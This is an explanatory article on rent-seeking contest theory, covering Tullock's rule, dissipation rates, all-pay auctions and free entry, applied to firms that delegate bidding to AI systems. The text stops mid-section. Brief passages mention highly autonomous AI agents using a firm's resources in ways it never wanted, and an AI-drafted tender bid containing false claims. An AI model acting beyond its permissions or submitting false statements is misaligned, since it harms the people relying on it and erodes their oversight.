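# Rent-seeking contests and how much of the gain from AI delegation they use up

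## What a contest is, and why it might use up the gains from AI delegation

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every contestant spends money or effort that it can't recover, whether it wins or loses. Examples include lawsuits, lobbying campaigns, wars and tenders for public contracts. The rivals' combined spending can equal a large part of the prize's value, because each improves its chances only by outdoing the others. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly with lobbyists and monopolists in mind. The same reasoning may apply to firms and states that delegate work to AI systems to get ahead of a rival, and that give those systems more speed and freedom than they would without competition.

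Suppose, with made-up figures, that two road-maintenance firms bid for one contract. Winning is worth $1 million to either firm after the cost of doing the work. Until recently, each firm's staff wrote its bid at a cost of $100,000, and each firm won about half the time. Now both can use AI systems to draft bids. If staff still check every page, a bid of the old quality costs only $40,000. But a firm can also let the system tailor the bid to the buyer, revise it until the deadline and submit it with hardly any human checking. That costs $20,000 in computing and staff time, plus an expected loss of $80,000 from uncaught errors, such as a false statement that leads buyers to bar the firm from later tenders. Such a bid beats a fully checked one 70 percent of the time.

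A firm's expected profit from the tender then depends on both firms' choices:

| | Rival checks every page | Rival hardly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm checks every page | $460,000 | $260,000 |
| Firm hardly checks | $600,000 | $400,000 |

The firm earns more by cutting the checks whatever its rival does, and the rival's payoffs are the same, so both cut them. Each again wins half the time and expects $400,000, the same as when its staff wrote everything by hand. The AI systems could have saved the two firms a combined $120,000, but the firms spent all of it trying to beat each other.

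In the example, the prize V is the contract, and the number of contestants n is two. Effort is whatever improves a contestant's chance of winning, and spending is the cost of that effort, which here includes the expected loss from errors. Luis Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* lists bidding for contracts among the standard examples, along with litigation and lobbying. The contest success function is the rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. The example uses a crude one, in which equal bids each win half the time and a barely checked bid beats a checked one seven times in ten. Corchón points out that the same function can also describe the shares of a prize that contestants divide. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) describes the function as the basic building block of contest theory, whose properties carry over to every model that uses it. The standard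 choice for forty years has been a form that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980.

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when neither firm could do better by changing its own choice alone. Both firms cutting the checks is an equilibrium. They would both be richer if they both checked every page, but that is not an equilibrium.

To measure how much of the prize the contestants use up, economists compare their costs with its value, which is how Dickson et al. define rent dissipation. As a rate:

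D = total spending by all contestants ÷ V

Dissipation is full when D equals 100 percent and partial when D is lower. When D is above 100 percent, it is called over-dissipation. In the example, D was 20 percent when staff wrote the bids, would fall to 8 percent if both firms checked their AI drafts, and returns to 20 percent in equilibrium. D is therefore different from the share of the AI gain that the firms lose. In equilibrium they lose the whole gain, although four fifths of the prize remains.

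### Where the idea came from

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists tried to measure what monopolies and tariffs cost a country, and their estimates were surprisingly small. Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in a Springer collection in 2008) starts from that puzzle. His *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003) cites two estimates for monopoly in the United States, 0.07 and 0.01 percent of gross national product. Economists counted only the loss from purchases that the higher price deterred. They treated the extra money that the remaining customers paid to the monopolist as a transfer, which makes one side poorer and the other richer by the same amount.

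Tullock objected that firms spend money to become monopolists. If a firm can secure a monopoly profit of $100 by investing $99, it will do so, and its profit after counting that investment will be $1. He compared this to theft, in which the stolen money only changes hands but the thief's time and the victim's spending on protection are lost. Hillman and Long (2017) stress in *Rent Seeking* that the loss comes before the transfer, because people use up resources planning thefts before anyone knows which thief will succeed.

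The name came seven years later, in Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). Krueger had found the idea independently while studying import controls. Some governments handed out import licences in proportion to factory capacity, so a firm could get more licences by building more plant. This could make sense even when existing machines stood idle and the total number of licences stayed the same. Krueger estimated that rents from government controls were worth 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone were worth about 15 percent of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. These figures measure the value of the rents, and Krueger did not estimate how much people spent pursuing them, as David Henderson notes in his encyclopedia entry for Econlib.

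In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (a 1974 working paper, published as an article in 1975), the legal scholar Richard Posner closed that gap with an assumption. Anyone can try to become a monopolist, he reasoned, so firms keep spending until the expected profit from trying is zero. Suppose ten firms with equal chances pursue a monopoly worth $1 million. Each will spend $100,000, so together they spend the whole million. The winner still looks very profitable, because the losers bear nine tenths of the cost. Posner thought this might explain why such costs had largely escaped notice.

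The assumption of full dissipation is convenient because it lets an economist estimate the waste from the size of the prize. Posner defended it as standard in economics and reasonable until better evidence appeared. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) explains that it may not hold, because special knowledge, connections or an incumbent's position can keep out all but a few contestants. The paper also shows that full dissipation can still occur with few contestants if the highest spender always wins. The two road firms have no third competitor to drive their profits to zero, and their contest success function does not guarantee that the higher spender wins, so D is only 20 percent.

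### Rents and transfers

"Rent" here means a payment above what it takes to keep someone or something in its present use. In Henderson's example, a worker who earns $150,000 but would stay for anything over $130,000 earns a rent of $20,000. For the road firms, V is the part of the contract price that exceeds the cost of the work and a normal return on it. Measuring dissipation against the full contract price would greatly understate it.

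An ordinary profit attracts competitors who offer customers something better or cheaper, which reduces the profit. Hillman and Long define a rent as a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not provide. Outsiders cannot enter and undercut the holder of a rent, so they use their resources trying to take the holder's place.

Whether spending is waste or only a transfer depends on where the money goes. Posner gives the example of television licences, which the US government awarded after formal hearings. Applicants spent real resources on lawyers and evidence. Under an auction, the winner would pay the government, which could use the money for something else. Posner argues that bribes also lead to waste, even though they transfer money, because they draw people into competing for the jobs in which officials collect them.

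Chips, electricity and engineers' hours that go into winning a tender are real costs, but part of what a firm pays an AI provider may be rent to the provider if the inputs are scarce. Posner allows for this case, in which the social cost is lower than what the contestants pay. D measures what the contestants give up, including the full payment, so it can overstate what society loses. Some contests also produce something useful. Corchón separates fights over monopoly rights, which a planner concerned with social welfare would stop, from contests in research and development, which the same planner might subsidise.

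### What contestants give up when they delegate

AI delegation means handing decisions or tasks to AI systems. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes a transfer of responsibility and accountability. The difference matters to a bidder because a firm can hand over authority and still be liable.

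A contestant can push delegation further by buying more speed, which mostly takes money. It can run more copies of an AI system, or run the system on faster hardware, to respond to a rival within minutes.

The firm can also allow more autonomy, which *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes as the degree to which an agent can operate without anyone else's involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from the authority to decide. A system might work unaided for a week on a bid and still lack permission to send it. Extending either one reduces the firm's control. *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that AI agents work from vague instructions, which leaves them more discretion over how to do the job. At the highest level of autonomy, *Intelligent AI Delegation* places agents that pursue any number of sub-goals without explicit checks or permissions. An agent may then use the firm's resources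 in ways the firm never wanted, and *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) treats the business income the firm forgoes as the cost.

The last margin is less human review, which makes errors more likely. Notes from Poland's *Firm excluded from Polish road tender after submitting AI generated bid* (2025) describes a case similar to the made-up one. The construction firm Exdrog submitted the lowest bid, 15.5 million zloty (€3.66 million), to maintain roads in the province of Małopolska. Competitors appealed, alleging that Exdrog's explanation for its low price cited tax rulings that did not exist. Poland's National Appeal Chamber found that the 280-page explanation contained false AI-generated information that the firm had failed to verify, and ruled that the roads authority must exclude the bid. Exdrog's chief executive disputes this account, saying that the ruling did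 not mention AI and that the chamber objected to an abnormally low price.

Review can also get worse without anyone deciding to cut it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) discusses a 2020 result that workers lose the incentive to gather information themselves, and "fall asleep at the wheel", when an AI system makes the decision often enough. Speed makes this worse, because a system that answers in minutes leaves a reviewer little time to read.

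Exdrog's exclusion is an example of private risk, the expected loss from AI errors that falls on the contestant who delegated. A firm has every reason to weigh that risk against its better odds of winning. A shared hazard is one that a contestant's choices raise for all contestants, so no single contestant has reason to weigh all of it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* raises this problem for AI agents whose actions impose costs on other firms.

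### The argument in five premises

The case that contests use up the gains from delegation needs five premises:

1. The prize is fixed.
2. Delegation improves a contestant's odds only relative to its rivals.
3. Delegation has a real cost, which the contestant does not get back.
4. Rivals can all do the same.
5. Nothing binds them to restraint.

Each contestant then delegates more to improve its odds, the others do the same, and the odds return to where they began. The prize has not grown, but everyone has put more into trying to win it, so the contest uses up most of the gains from delegation.

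The argument can fail at any of its five premises. Even if all five are true, they show only that contestants lose something, which isn't enough to support the word "largely". How much contestants lose depends on the contest success function and the number of contestants, which is why Posner needed his zero-profit assumption.

Academic publishing comes close to meeting the first two premises. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models authors who use AI to polish their papers as contestants for a fixed prize, and when they all polish equally, the polishing only dissipates the rent. Road maintenance is less clear-cut. An AI system that writes a more persuasive bid only changes the bidders' odds of winning, but one that plans cheaper repairs saves money whoever wins, even if rivals use the same system. Contestants' efforts can also change the size of the prize, in which case the first premise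 fails.

The third premise would fail if AI drafts cost nothing and carried no risk, since firms could then send any number of them without losing anything. But the head of Poland's chamber of commerce for roads told a newspaper after the Exdrog ruling that checking an AI system's output can take as long as preparing the documents by hand. If that is typical, a firm can save a lot only by skipping proper checks and accepting the risk of errors.

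Some evidence suggests that rivals can all do the same. *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes an adviser at the US Department of Transportation, who said that a request for information or proposals used to bring in perhaps 10 responses and now brings 500, "because everybody puts it in a chatbot". This is one official's estimate, given at a conference, and a request for information is market research, with no contract to win. Still, vendors already sell software that drafts the responses. Much of the burden falls on the agencies that must read the responses, and D leaves it out because agencies are not contestants. The premise that rivals can all do the same is weaker where only one contestant has the best system, since that contestant may keep its lead and most of the lead's value.

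Buyers have begun to look for restraint. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked vendors how it could tell hands-on capability from purely AI-written responses. Penalties are another way to encourage restraint, but they must be large enough. In the example of the two road firms, cutting the checks gains a firm $200,000 in expected winnings and saves it $20,000 in preparation, so both firms would check every page only if the expected loss from errors exceeded $220,000. A smaller penalty can leave them worse off than no penalty. If the expected loss rose from $80,000 to $200,000, both would still cut the checks, each would expect $280,000 instead of $400,000, and D would rise to 44 percent.

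## The Tullock contest and the share of the prize that is spent

The two road firms had only two kinds of bid to choose from, and the example simply stated how often each kind would win. Working out what contestants spend when they can choose any amount takes a contest success function that covers every combination of efforts. The standard form, from Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted in 2008), does this. If the contestants' efforts are x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, contestant 1 wins with probability

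p₁ = x₁ᴿ ÷ (x₁ᴿ + x₂ᴿ + … + xₙᴿ)

If nobody makes any effort, everyone has the same chance of winning. With R = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort earns one ticket, so a contestant with 30 of the 100 tickets wins 30 percent of the time.

### What decisiveness means for AI delegation

The exponent R is the contest's decisiveness. A high R magnifies small differences in effort, and an R below 1 shrinks them. Against a single rival, a contestant's chances of winning are:

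| R | With 10 percent more effort than the rival | With twice the rival's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 percent | 59 percent |
| 1 | 52 percent | 67 percent |
| 2 | 55 percent | 80 percent |
| 20 | 87 percent | almost 100 percent |

*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes the exponent R as a measure of noise. When R is close to zero, the outcome is a lottery that effort barely influences. As R grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort always wins.

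When effort is AI delegation, R depends on how the contest picks its winner. Suppose an online exchange gives each haulage job to the first carrier that accepts it, and two carriers let AI systems accept jobs without asking anyone. If one system responds in 100 milliseconds and the other in 110, the faster one gets nearly every job, so R for speed is very high. The roads authority, by contrast, takes bids for several weeks and gives no advantage to early ones. Finishing a draft in one hour instead of two leaves a little more time for revision but hardly changes the odds of winning, so R for speed is close to zero. The firms can still compete on how persuasive their bids are, and R may be higher for persuasiveness.

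Decisiveness can also change over time. If the authority finds a more accurate way to score bids, luck matters less and R rises.

### What each contestant spends

Suppose that all contestants value the prize at V, pay c for each unit of effort, choose their efforts at the same time and care only about their average profit. Contestant 1 then expects to make

V·p₁ − c·x₁

It should add effort as long as the extra chance of winning is worth more than the effort costs. Differentiating Tullock's rule shows that p₁ rises with effort at the rate R·p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ x₁. Multiplying by V gives the value of a further unit of effort, and the contestant stops where this equals the unit's cost:

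V·R·p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ x₁ = c

Multiplying both sides by x₁ leaves the contestant's total spending on the right:

c·x₁ = R·V·p₁(1 − p₁)

In a symmetric equilibrium, contestants make the same effort, so two contestants each win half the time. Substituting p₁ = ½ gives spending of RV/4 each and RV/2 in total, so D = R/2. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) derive the same result in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*.

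With n contestants, each wins with probability 1/n and spends RV(n − 1)/n², which is also what Corchón finds. Multiplying by n and dividing by V gives the dissipation rate:

D = R(n − 1)/n

The cost of a unit of effort, c, has dropped out, because contestants who face a higher c buy proportionally less effort. For a prize of 100, the formula gives:

| Contestants | R | Spending by each | Expected profit of each | D |
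|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 percent |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 100 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 80 percent |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 90 percent |

Each contestant spends less as more join, but total spending rises. Under Tullock's rule with R = 1, Posner's ten firms would spend $90,000 each instead of $100,000, so his assumption of full dissipation is nearly correct in that case. Two firms would spend only half of the prize between them, so the assumption would be badly wrong.

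Tullock objected to the assumption of full dissipation because marginal and average cost can differ, as they do in the contest between two firms with R = 1. If the rival spends $25 on a prize of $100, a firm's first dollar adds about 4 percentage points to its chance of winning and is worth about $4. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar is worth only $1, which happens at $25. It breaks even on that dollar but makes money on all the earlier ones, which gives it the profit of 25 in the table.

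### When staying out is better

The derivation finds an effort that a contestant would not want to change slightly. It doesn't check whether the contestant would do better by making no effort at all. Each contestant's expected profit is V/n minus its spending, or

V(n − R(n − 1)) ÷ n²

This is negative when R is greater than n/(n − 1). That limit on R is 2 for two contestants, 1.25 for five and about 1.11 for ten. D is exactly 100 percent at the limit, so the formula never gives a valid figure above 100 percent.

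With two contestants and R = 3, for example, the formula implies that each would spend 75 for a 50% chance of winning a prize of 100. Each would lose 25 on average, and either could avoid the loss by spending nothing. But Baye and colleagues point out that if one stayed out, the other would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the first would then want to re-enter. So no pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium, and the contestants have to vary their spending at random.

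Perez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992), in *A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games*, worked out all the equilibria in which contestants choose fixed amounts. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, extended the analysis to contestants who differ. They show that when R is above 1, no more than R/(R − 1) contestants can be active in such an equilibrium. With R = 1.25, at most five can be active, however many firms are eligible. The n in the formula is therefore the number of contestants that take part, which can be much smaller than the number eligible.

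### Reasons for using Tullock's rule

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived the rule from general conditions that a contest might meet. In Corchón's version, they are:

- Any effort above zero gives some chance of winning.
- More effort raises a contestant's own chance and lowers everyone else's.
- Only efforts matter, so two contestants who swapped efforts would also swap chances.
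- The efforts of people outside the contest have no effect on it.
- If one contestant drops out, the chances of the others stay in the same ratio to one another.
- Multiplying everyone's effort by the same number changes nobody's chances, so it doesn't matter whether they count their spending in dollars or cents.

The conditions other than the one about multiplying efforts imply only that each contestant's effort earns it a score, and that its chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The condition about multiplying efforts makes the score xᴿ. The proof needs at least three contestants, and Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that other rules can meet the conditions when there are only two.

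The condition about dropping out is the most doubtful. Corchón gives the example of a league in which Team 1 always does better than Team 2 in their matches against each other. Team 3 always loses both its matches against Team 2, but it beats Team 1 twice half the time and loses to it twice the other half. Team 2 wins the league whenever Team 3 beats Team 1, so Teams 1 and 2 each win half the time. Without Team 3, Team 1 would always win. Bids written with the same AI system may also break the condition. If a third bid closely resembles the second, it will probably reduce the second bid's chance of winning more than the first's.

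Research contests offer a different justification for Tullock's rule, which fits AI systems that produce many attempts at once. Suppose two firms have AI systems generate product designs, and the best design wins a patent. If every design is an independent draw from the same range of quality, each is equally likely to be the best. A firm that generates 60 of 100 designs then wins 60 percent of the time, which is Tullock's rule with R = 1. Jia and colleagues credit this result to Baye and Hoppe, who built on work by Fullerton and McAfee. The result depends on the draws being independent. If a system keeps producing variations on one idea, each further attempt adds less to its firm's chance of winning, and the firm would face something closer to an R below 1.

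When contestants divide a market, p is each one's share of it. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) also allows this reading. Suppose two insurers use AI agents to compete for customers who will bring them a combined profit of $100 million whatever the insurers do. With R = 1, each insurer spends $25 million and gets half of the customers. The derivation is the same as before, because getting half of the profit for certain is worth as much on average as an even chance of getting all of it. Neither insurer risks ending up with nothing, but together they still spend half the prize.

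### The difficulty of measuring R

With two contestants, D rises from nearly zero to 100 percent as R rises from nearly zero to 2. Predicting a dissipation rate therefore requires a good estimate of R, and economists have produced few. Jia and colleagues found a large theoretical literature on contest success functions but only a small one that estimates them from data.

One reason is that researchers can rarely observe effort. They use substitutes, such as casualties or troop numbers in studies of war, and errors in these measures distort the estimates. The same problem arises when firms delegate work to AI, since outsiders seldom know how much of the AI's work a firm's staff checked.

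The choice of substitute can greatly change the estimate of R, as the road firms show. Counting the expected loss from errors, a barely checked bid cost two and a half times as much as a checked one and beat it seven times in ten, which implies an R of about 0.92. Suppose the barely checked bid also went through ten times as many revisions. A researcher with data only on revisions would estimate R at about 0.37. For two firms that could spend any amount, D is 46 percent under the first estimate and 18 percent under the second. The formula assumes that each unit of effort costs the same, so the estimate based on spending is the right one to use.

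Results can also influence effort. When Jia estimated contest success functions from professional basketball, he left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then often rest their best players. He also left out games after March 31, when some teams already knew where they would finish. A firm that has lost several tenders might do fewer checks in the hope of winning the next one. Its record would make delegation look less effective than it is.

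Even good data may not show which rule is correct. Jia and colleagues cite a 1983 survey's conclusion that telling apart two of the main alternatives to Tullock's rule would take an unrealistic amount of data. It therefore matters which conclusions also hold under other rules.

### What survives under other rules

Many alternatives also set a contestant's chance equal to its score divided by everyone's total, but calculate the score differently. The derivation still works for equal contestants if R is replaced by the percentage by which the score rises when effort rises by 1 percent. That percentage can't exceed 1 if each further unit of effort adds no more to the score than the one before. Under any such formula, two equal contestants spend at most half of the prize, and five spend at most four fifths.

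One such alternative gives contestants a head start, a score they have before making any effort. A road firm's reputation might work this way. Yu shows that head starts conflict with the condition that multiplying all efforts by the same number leaves the chances unchanged. They also tend to reduce spending, because they partly replace effort. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100 with R = 1, and each has a head start worth 5 of spending. Each then spends 20 instead of 25, so D falls from 50 to 40 percent.

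It is less certain that a low R limits spending in a large contest. Under Tullock's rule with R = 0.5, D approaches 50 percent as the number of contestants grows, so at least half the prize is left unspent however many compete. Cornes and Hartley trace this to an odd feature of the rule, which is that when R is below 1, the first tiny bit of effort raises the score at an infinite rate. They think it more plausible that this rate has an upper limit, and they prove that D then approaches 100 percent as the number of identical contestants grows, even if returns to effort diminish.

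The difference can be large. Suppose the prize is 100, each unit of effort costs 1, and the score is √(x + 1) − 1 instead of √x. The two scores behave much alike for large efforts, but with ten contestants D is 62 percent instead of 45, and with a hundred it is 86 percent instead of 49.5.

Other rules drop the ratio altogether. Under Tullock's rule, a response time of 10 milliseconds against 11 gives a carrier the same advantage as 100 against 110. But if random network delays run to a few milliseconds, a lead of 10 milliseconds is much safer than a lead of 1. Hirshleifer proposed a rule in which only the difference between efforts counts:

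p₁ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(k(x₂ − x₁)))

Here k plays a role similar to R's. Hirshleifer thought the rule suited conflicts in which a side that makes no effort need not lose everything, because the losing side can retreat to safety or the winner is tired or poorly informed.

Two contestants can both spend nothing in equilibrium under Hirshleifer's rule, but not under Tullock's, where either could then take the whole prize with the smallest effort. Under Hirshleifer's rule with a prize of $100 and k = 0.04, the first dollar raises a contestant's chance of winning by 1 percentage point, which is worth exactly $1, and each further dollar is worth less. Neither contestant gains by spending, so each expects $50 and D is zero.

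Adding contestants does not necessarily increase spending either. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun study the same kind of rule with any number of contestants, who may value the prize differently. Unless noise is low, at most one contestant makes any effort in equilibrium.

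## What makes dissipation full, and what keeps it partial

Under Tullock's rule with R = 1, two equal contestants together spend half of the prize. The economists Aidt and Hillman name two settings in which contestants spend all of it on average: an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort always wins, and a contest that anyone can enter, if the entrants don't mind risk.

### When the highest effort always wins

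Suppose the two carriers whose AI systems race to accept haulage jobs each decide at the start of the month how much to spend on speed. The faster system gets all of the month's jobs, which are worth $100,000 in profit. As in the contest with R = 3, no pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium. If one carrier always spent $40,000, for example, the other would spend a dollar more and get all the jobs.

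Each carrier therefore needs a mixed strategy, which means choosing its spending at random, with set probabilities, so that the rival can't predict it. Hillman and Samet worked out the probabilities. Let F(x) be the probability that the rival spends less than x. A carrier that spends x then expects to make

V·F(x) − x

It will randomise over a range of amounts only if they all earn the same on average, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones. Spending almost nothing is in the range and earns almost nothing, because the rival nearly always spends more. Every other amount in the range must therefore earn zero too, which gives

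F(x) = x ÷ V

Each carrier is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and V. On average, each spends $50,000 and the two together spend $100,000, so D is 100 percent.

Adding contestants doesn't change average total spending. With n contestants, each must outspend the other n − 1 to win, so the distribution of its spending, F, satisfies F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = x ÷ V. Each spends V/n on average, but the amount varies widely. With ten contestants, each spends less than 0.2 percent of the prize half of the time and occasionally spends a great deal. In other equilibria, some contestants always stay out, and the rest still use up the whole prize on average.

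Hillman and Samet compare this with a war of attrition, in which whoever holds out longest wins, and spends only as much as the last rival had spent before giving up. Two AI agents that keep improving their offers until one side stops would be in a similar position. Dissipation is again full on average, but here a single contestant can spend more than the prize is worth.

Most contests leave some room for luck, so R is finite. Baye and colleagues proved that whenever R is above 2, two contestants have an equilibrium in which they spend random amounts, and that they use up the whole prize on average if they can spend any amount. If they must spend in whole dollars, they keep at most two dollars between them. Raising R further above 2 therefore changes how they randomise but not what they spend on average.

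### Full dissipation without randomising

The firms whose AI systems generate designs for a patent had an R of 1, so two of them would together spend half of the prize. That result assumes each firm fixes its number of designs in advance. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) instead lets each firm look at a design before deciding whether to pay for another, and this change is enough to make dissipation full.

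In equilibrium, all firms set the same quality bar and stop at the first design that clears it. A design exactly at the bar is sure to lose, because every rival's final design will be better, so submitting it is worth nothing. A firm with such a design is indifferent between submitting it and continuing, so continuing is also worth nothing, and the firm's expected profit is zero from the start. If n firms compete for a prize of V and each design costs c, each firm accepts a fraction nc/V of designs. With two firms, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per design, each firm accepts only the best 2 percent and generates 50 designs on average, so the two firms together spend 100 on average.

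The result holds for any distribution of quality, but it depends on unlimited attempts. If a deadline leaves time for ten designs each, the two firms can't spend more than 20 between them. Ozdenoren and Erkurt note that AI laboratories tuning their model architectures face a similar contest, except that their prize isn't fixed. A laboratory's earnings also depend on how good its model is, and more than one laboratory can profit.

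### Why average spending can't exceed the prize

With two contestants and R = 3, the formula for D gives 150 percent. Tullock defended such figures for years. MBA students in experiments with those settings did not overspend on average, and Tullock thought this was because they were calculating incorrectly, according to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1999).

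The formula is invalid at that R, and Baye and colleagues gave a short proof that no equilibrium can have a D above 100 percent:

1. Any contestant can spend nothing, and its expected profit is then at least zero.
2. In equilibrium, every contestant does at least as well as it would by spending nothing, so nobody expects a loss.
3. Somebody always wins, so the contestants' expected profits add up to V minus their total expected spending.
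4. That sum can't be negative, so total expected spending can't exceed V.

The proof works for any contest in which the contestants' chances of winning lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, including contests that don't follow Tullock's rule. It also assumes that a contestant who spends nothing loses nothing, which isn't true if rivals' delegation creates a shared hazard.

Baye and colleagues used their result to reinterpret an experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which pairs of people competed for $8 with R = 3. The formula implied that each person would spend $6, but they spent $3.34 on average, a D of 84 percent. Baye and colleagues' corrected prediction is at least $3.90 each, or a D between 97.5 and 100 percent. Spending was still below that by more than chance would explain, and Baye and colleagues suspect that the participants disliked risk.

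The limit applies only to average spending. When each of two carriers spends a random amount between 0 and V, their combined spending exceeds V half of the time. Baye and colleagues calculated that this probability falls toward 44 percent as the number of contestants in an all-pay auction grows. Someone who saw only one month of the carriers' accounts could easily conclude that they were competing irrationally, even if both were playing the equilibrium.

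The proof also assumes that contestants care about their own profit. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* instead assumes that a strategy survives if nobody who departs from it does better than the others. Spending can then pay off if it hurts a rival more than the spender, and average spending can exceed the prize. If entry is costly, such overspending can occur under any version of Tullock's rule.

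### Free entry

Even a contest with a low R can use up the prize if newcomers keep joining. With R = 1 and a prize of 100, each of n contestants makes 100/n² after paying for effort but before the cost of entering. Suppose entry costs 4, perhaps for a licence and for connecting an AI system to the buyer's portal. Five firms can enter and break even, but a sixth would lose money. The five spend 80 on effort and 20 on entry, so D is 100 percent. If entry cost 1, ten firms would enter and spend 90 on effort and 10 on entry. A modest entry cost reduces the number of contestants without saving much of the prize. A small profit can remain if no number of firms would exactly break even. If entry cost 5, for example, four firms would enter and keep a total of 5.

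A large entry cost can preserve most of the prize if firms can see who has already entered. Suppose the cost is 30. One firm makes about 70 by entering alone, since it needs hardly any effort to win. A second firm would make only 25 from the contest, less than the entry cost, so it stays out. D is therefore about 30 percent.

But two firms may have to decide at the same time. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, analysed this case. Each potential contestant enters with a probability that makes entering worth exactly zero on average, and those who enter see how many rivals they have before choosing their effort. In the example with an entry cost of 30, that probability is 93 percent for each firm:

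| Who enters | How often | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 87.1 percent | 110 |
| One firm | 12.4 percent | 30 |
| Neither firm | 0.4 percent | 0 |

The firms usually overspend, but their average spending is 99.6, which equals the average value of the prize after allowing for the small chance that nobody claims it. When firms cannot see each other's entry, the entry cost preserves almost none of the prize, compared with 70 percent at the same entry cost when they can.

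This requires firms to know how many others might enter. Higgins and colleagues mention the economist Frank Knight's example of the California gold rush, when people overinvested because they couldn't tell how many others would stake claims. Firms that can all suddenly draft bids with AI may be in the same position for a while.

Dissipation also depends on whether contestants choose to enter. *Contests with a stochastic number of players* (Lim and Matros, 2009) models contests in which chance decides who takes part, for example through which firms happen to hear of a tender. Adding potential contestants then always raises total spending. *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2007) lets contestants choose whether to enter, without seeing who else has entered, and requires those who enter to spend a minimum amount. If R is high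 enough, adding potential rivals makes each contestant enter less often, and total spending can fall.

Hillman and Samet's all-pay auction illustrates the size of this effect. If the prize is 100 and a contestant must spend at least 20 to have any chance, two contestants together spend 96 on average, and a very large number spend only about 80 in total. The contestants in the larger contest don't gain the remaining 20, because there is about a 20% chance that nobody enters and the prize goes unclaimed. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues call this a lost treasure. It is a loss to society if the contest would have produced something new, such as a drug, but not if it would only have moved existing wealth between owners.

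### Unequal contestants

Full dissipation also depends on the contestants being alike. Suppose one firm in an all-pay auction values a contract at 100, because it already has depots nearby, and its only rival values it at 50. The rival will never spend more than 50, so the stronger firm can guarantee a win and a profit of nearly 50 by spending just over 50. It therefore won't accept a lower expected profit. In equilibrium, it is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 50, and averages 25. The weaker firm spends nothing half the time and otherwise chooses its spending the same way, so it averages 12.5.

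Total spending is 37.5, less than the 50 that two firms would spend if both valued the contract at 50, even though one firm's prize has doubled. In general, with values v₁ > v₂, the firms spend v₂/2 and v₂²/(2v₁) respectively. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) cites later work showing that Tullock's rule has an equilibrium with the same spending whenever R is at least 2. With R = 1, the two firms would spend 33.3 in total, so inequality of this size removes most of the difference in spending between a decisive contest and a noisy one.

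A better AI system has a similar effect. If both firms value the prize at 100 but one firm's system lets it pay half as much per unit of effort, each spends 25 in an all-pay auction. D falls to 50 percent, and the firm with the better system keeps the other half of the prize's value.

In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) use the fact that contestants value the prize differently, and that those with the least to gain don't compete, to explain why so few take an active part in political contests and why they spend so little.

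Kirkegaard shows that this reasoning can fail when firms don't know each other's values. Private information lowers dissipation even between equals. If two firms' values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, they spend 33.3 in total on average, while the winner values the prize at 66.7. But making one firm slightly stronger raises the spending of both, because the weaker firm can't be sure it is weaker in this particular contest and so has less reason to hold back. A small lead in AI systems might therefore increase spending if rivals can only guess at each other's position, whereas a lead that everyone can see would reduce it.

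### Risk aversion

A contestant that dislikes risk will pay less for a chance of winning. Suppose two contestants each value an even chance of $100 the same as $38 for certain, and their wealth doesn't affect how they feel about such gambles. Under one standard model of these preferences, Hillman and Samet's solution implies that they would spend a total of about $84 in an all-pay auction for $100. Dissipation stays partial no matter how many such contestants join.

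This protection is weak if anyone can enter. Higgins and colleagues point out that when enough potential contestants don't mind risk, they may be the only ones who enter, and together they may spend as much as the prize is worth. A company that bids for hundreds of contracts a year can treat each bid as a small gamble and may crowd out firms for which a single loss would be serious.

### Contests made of many battles

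Rivals often compete in stages, and the result of one stage affects how hard they try in the next. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 that goes to the first to win two battles, with R = 1 in each. If they split the first two battles, the third is an ordinary contest in which both spend 25 and expect a profit of 25. In the second battle, the firm that won the first stands to gain 75, since it gets 100 if it wins and a position worth 25 if it loses. Its rival stands to gain 25. The leader spends about 14 and the rival about 5, and the leader wins this battle three times out of four.

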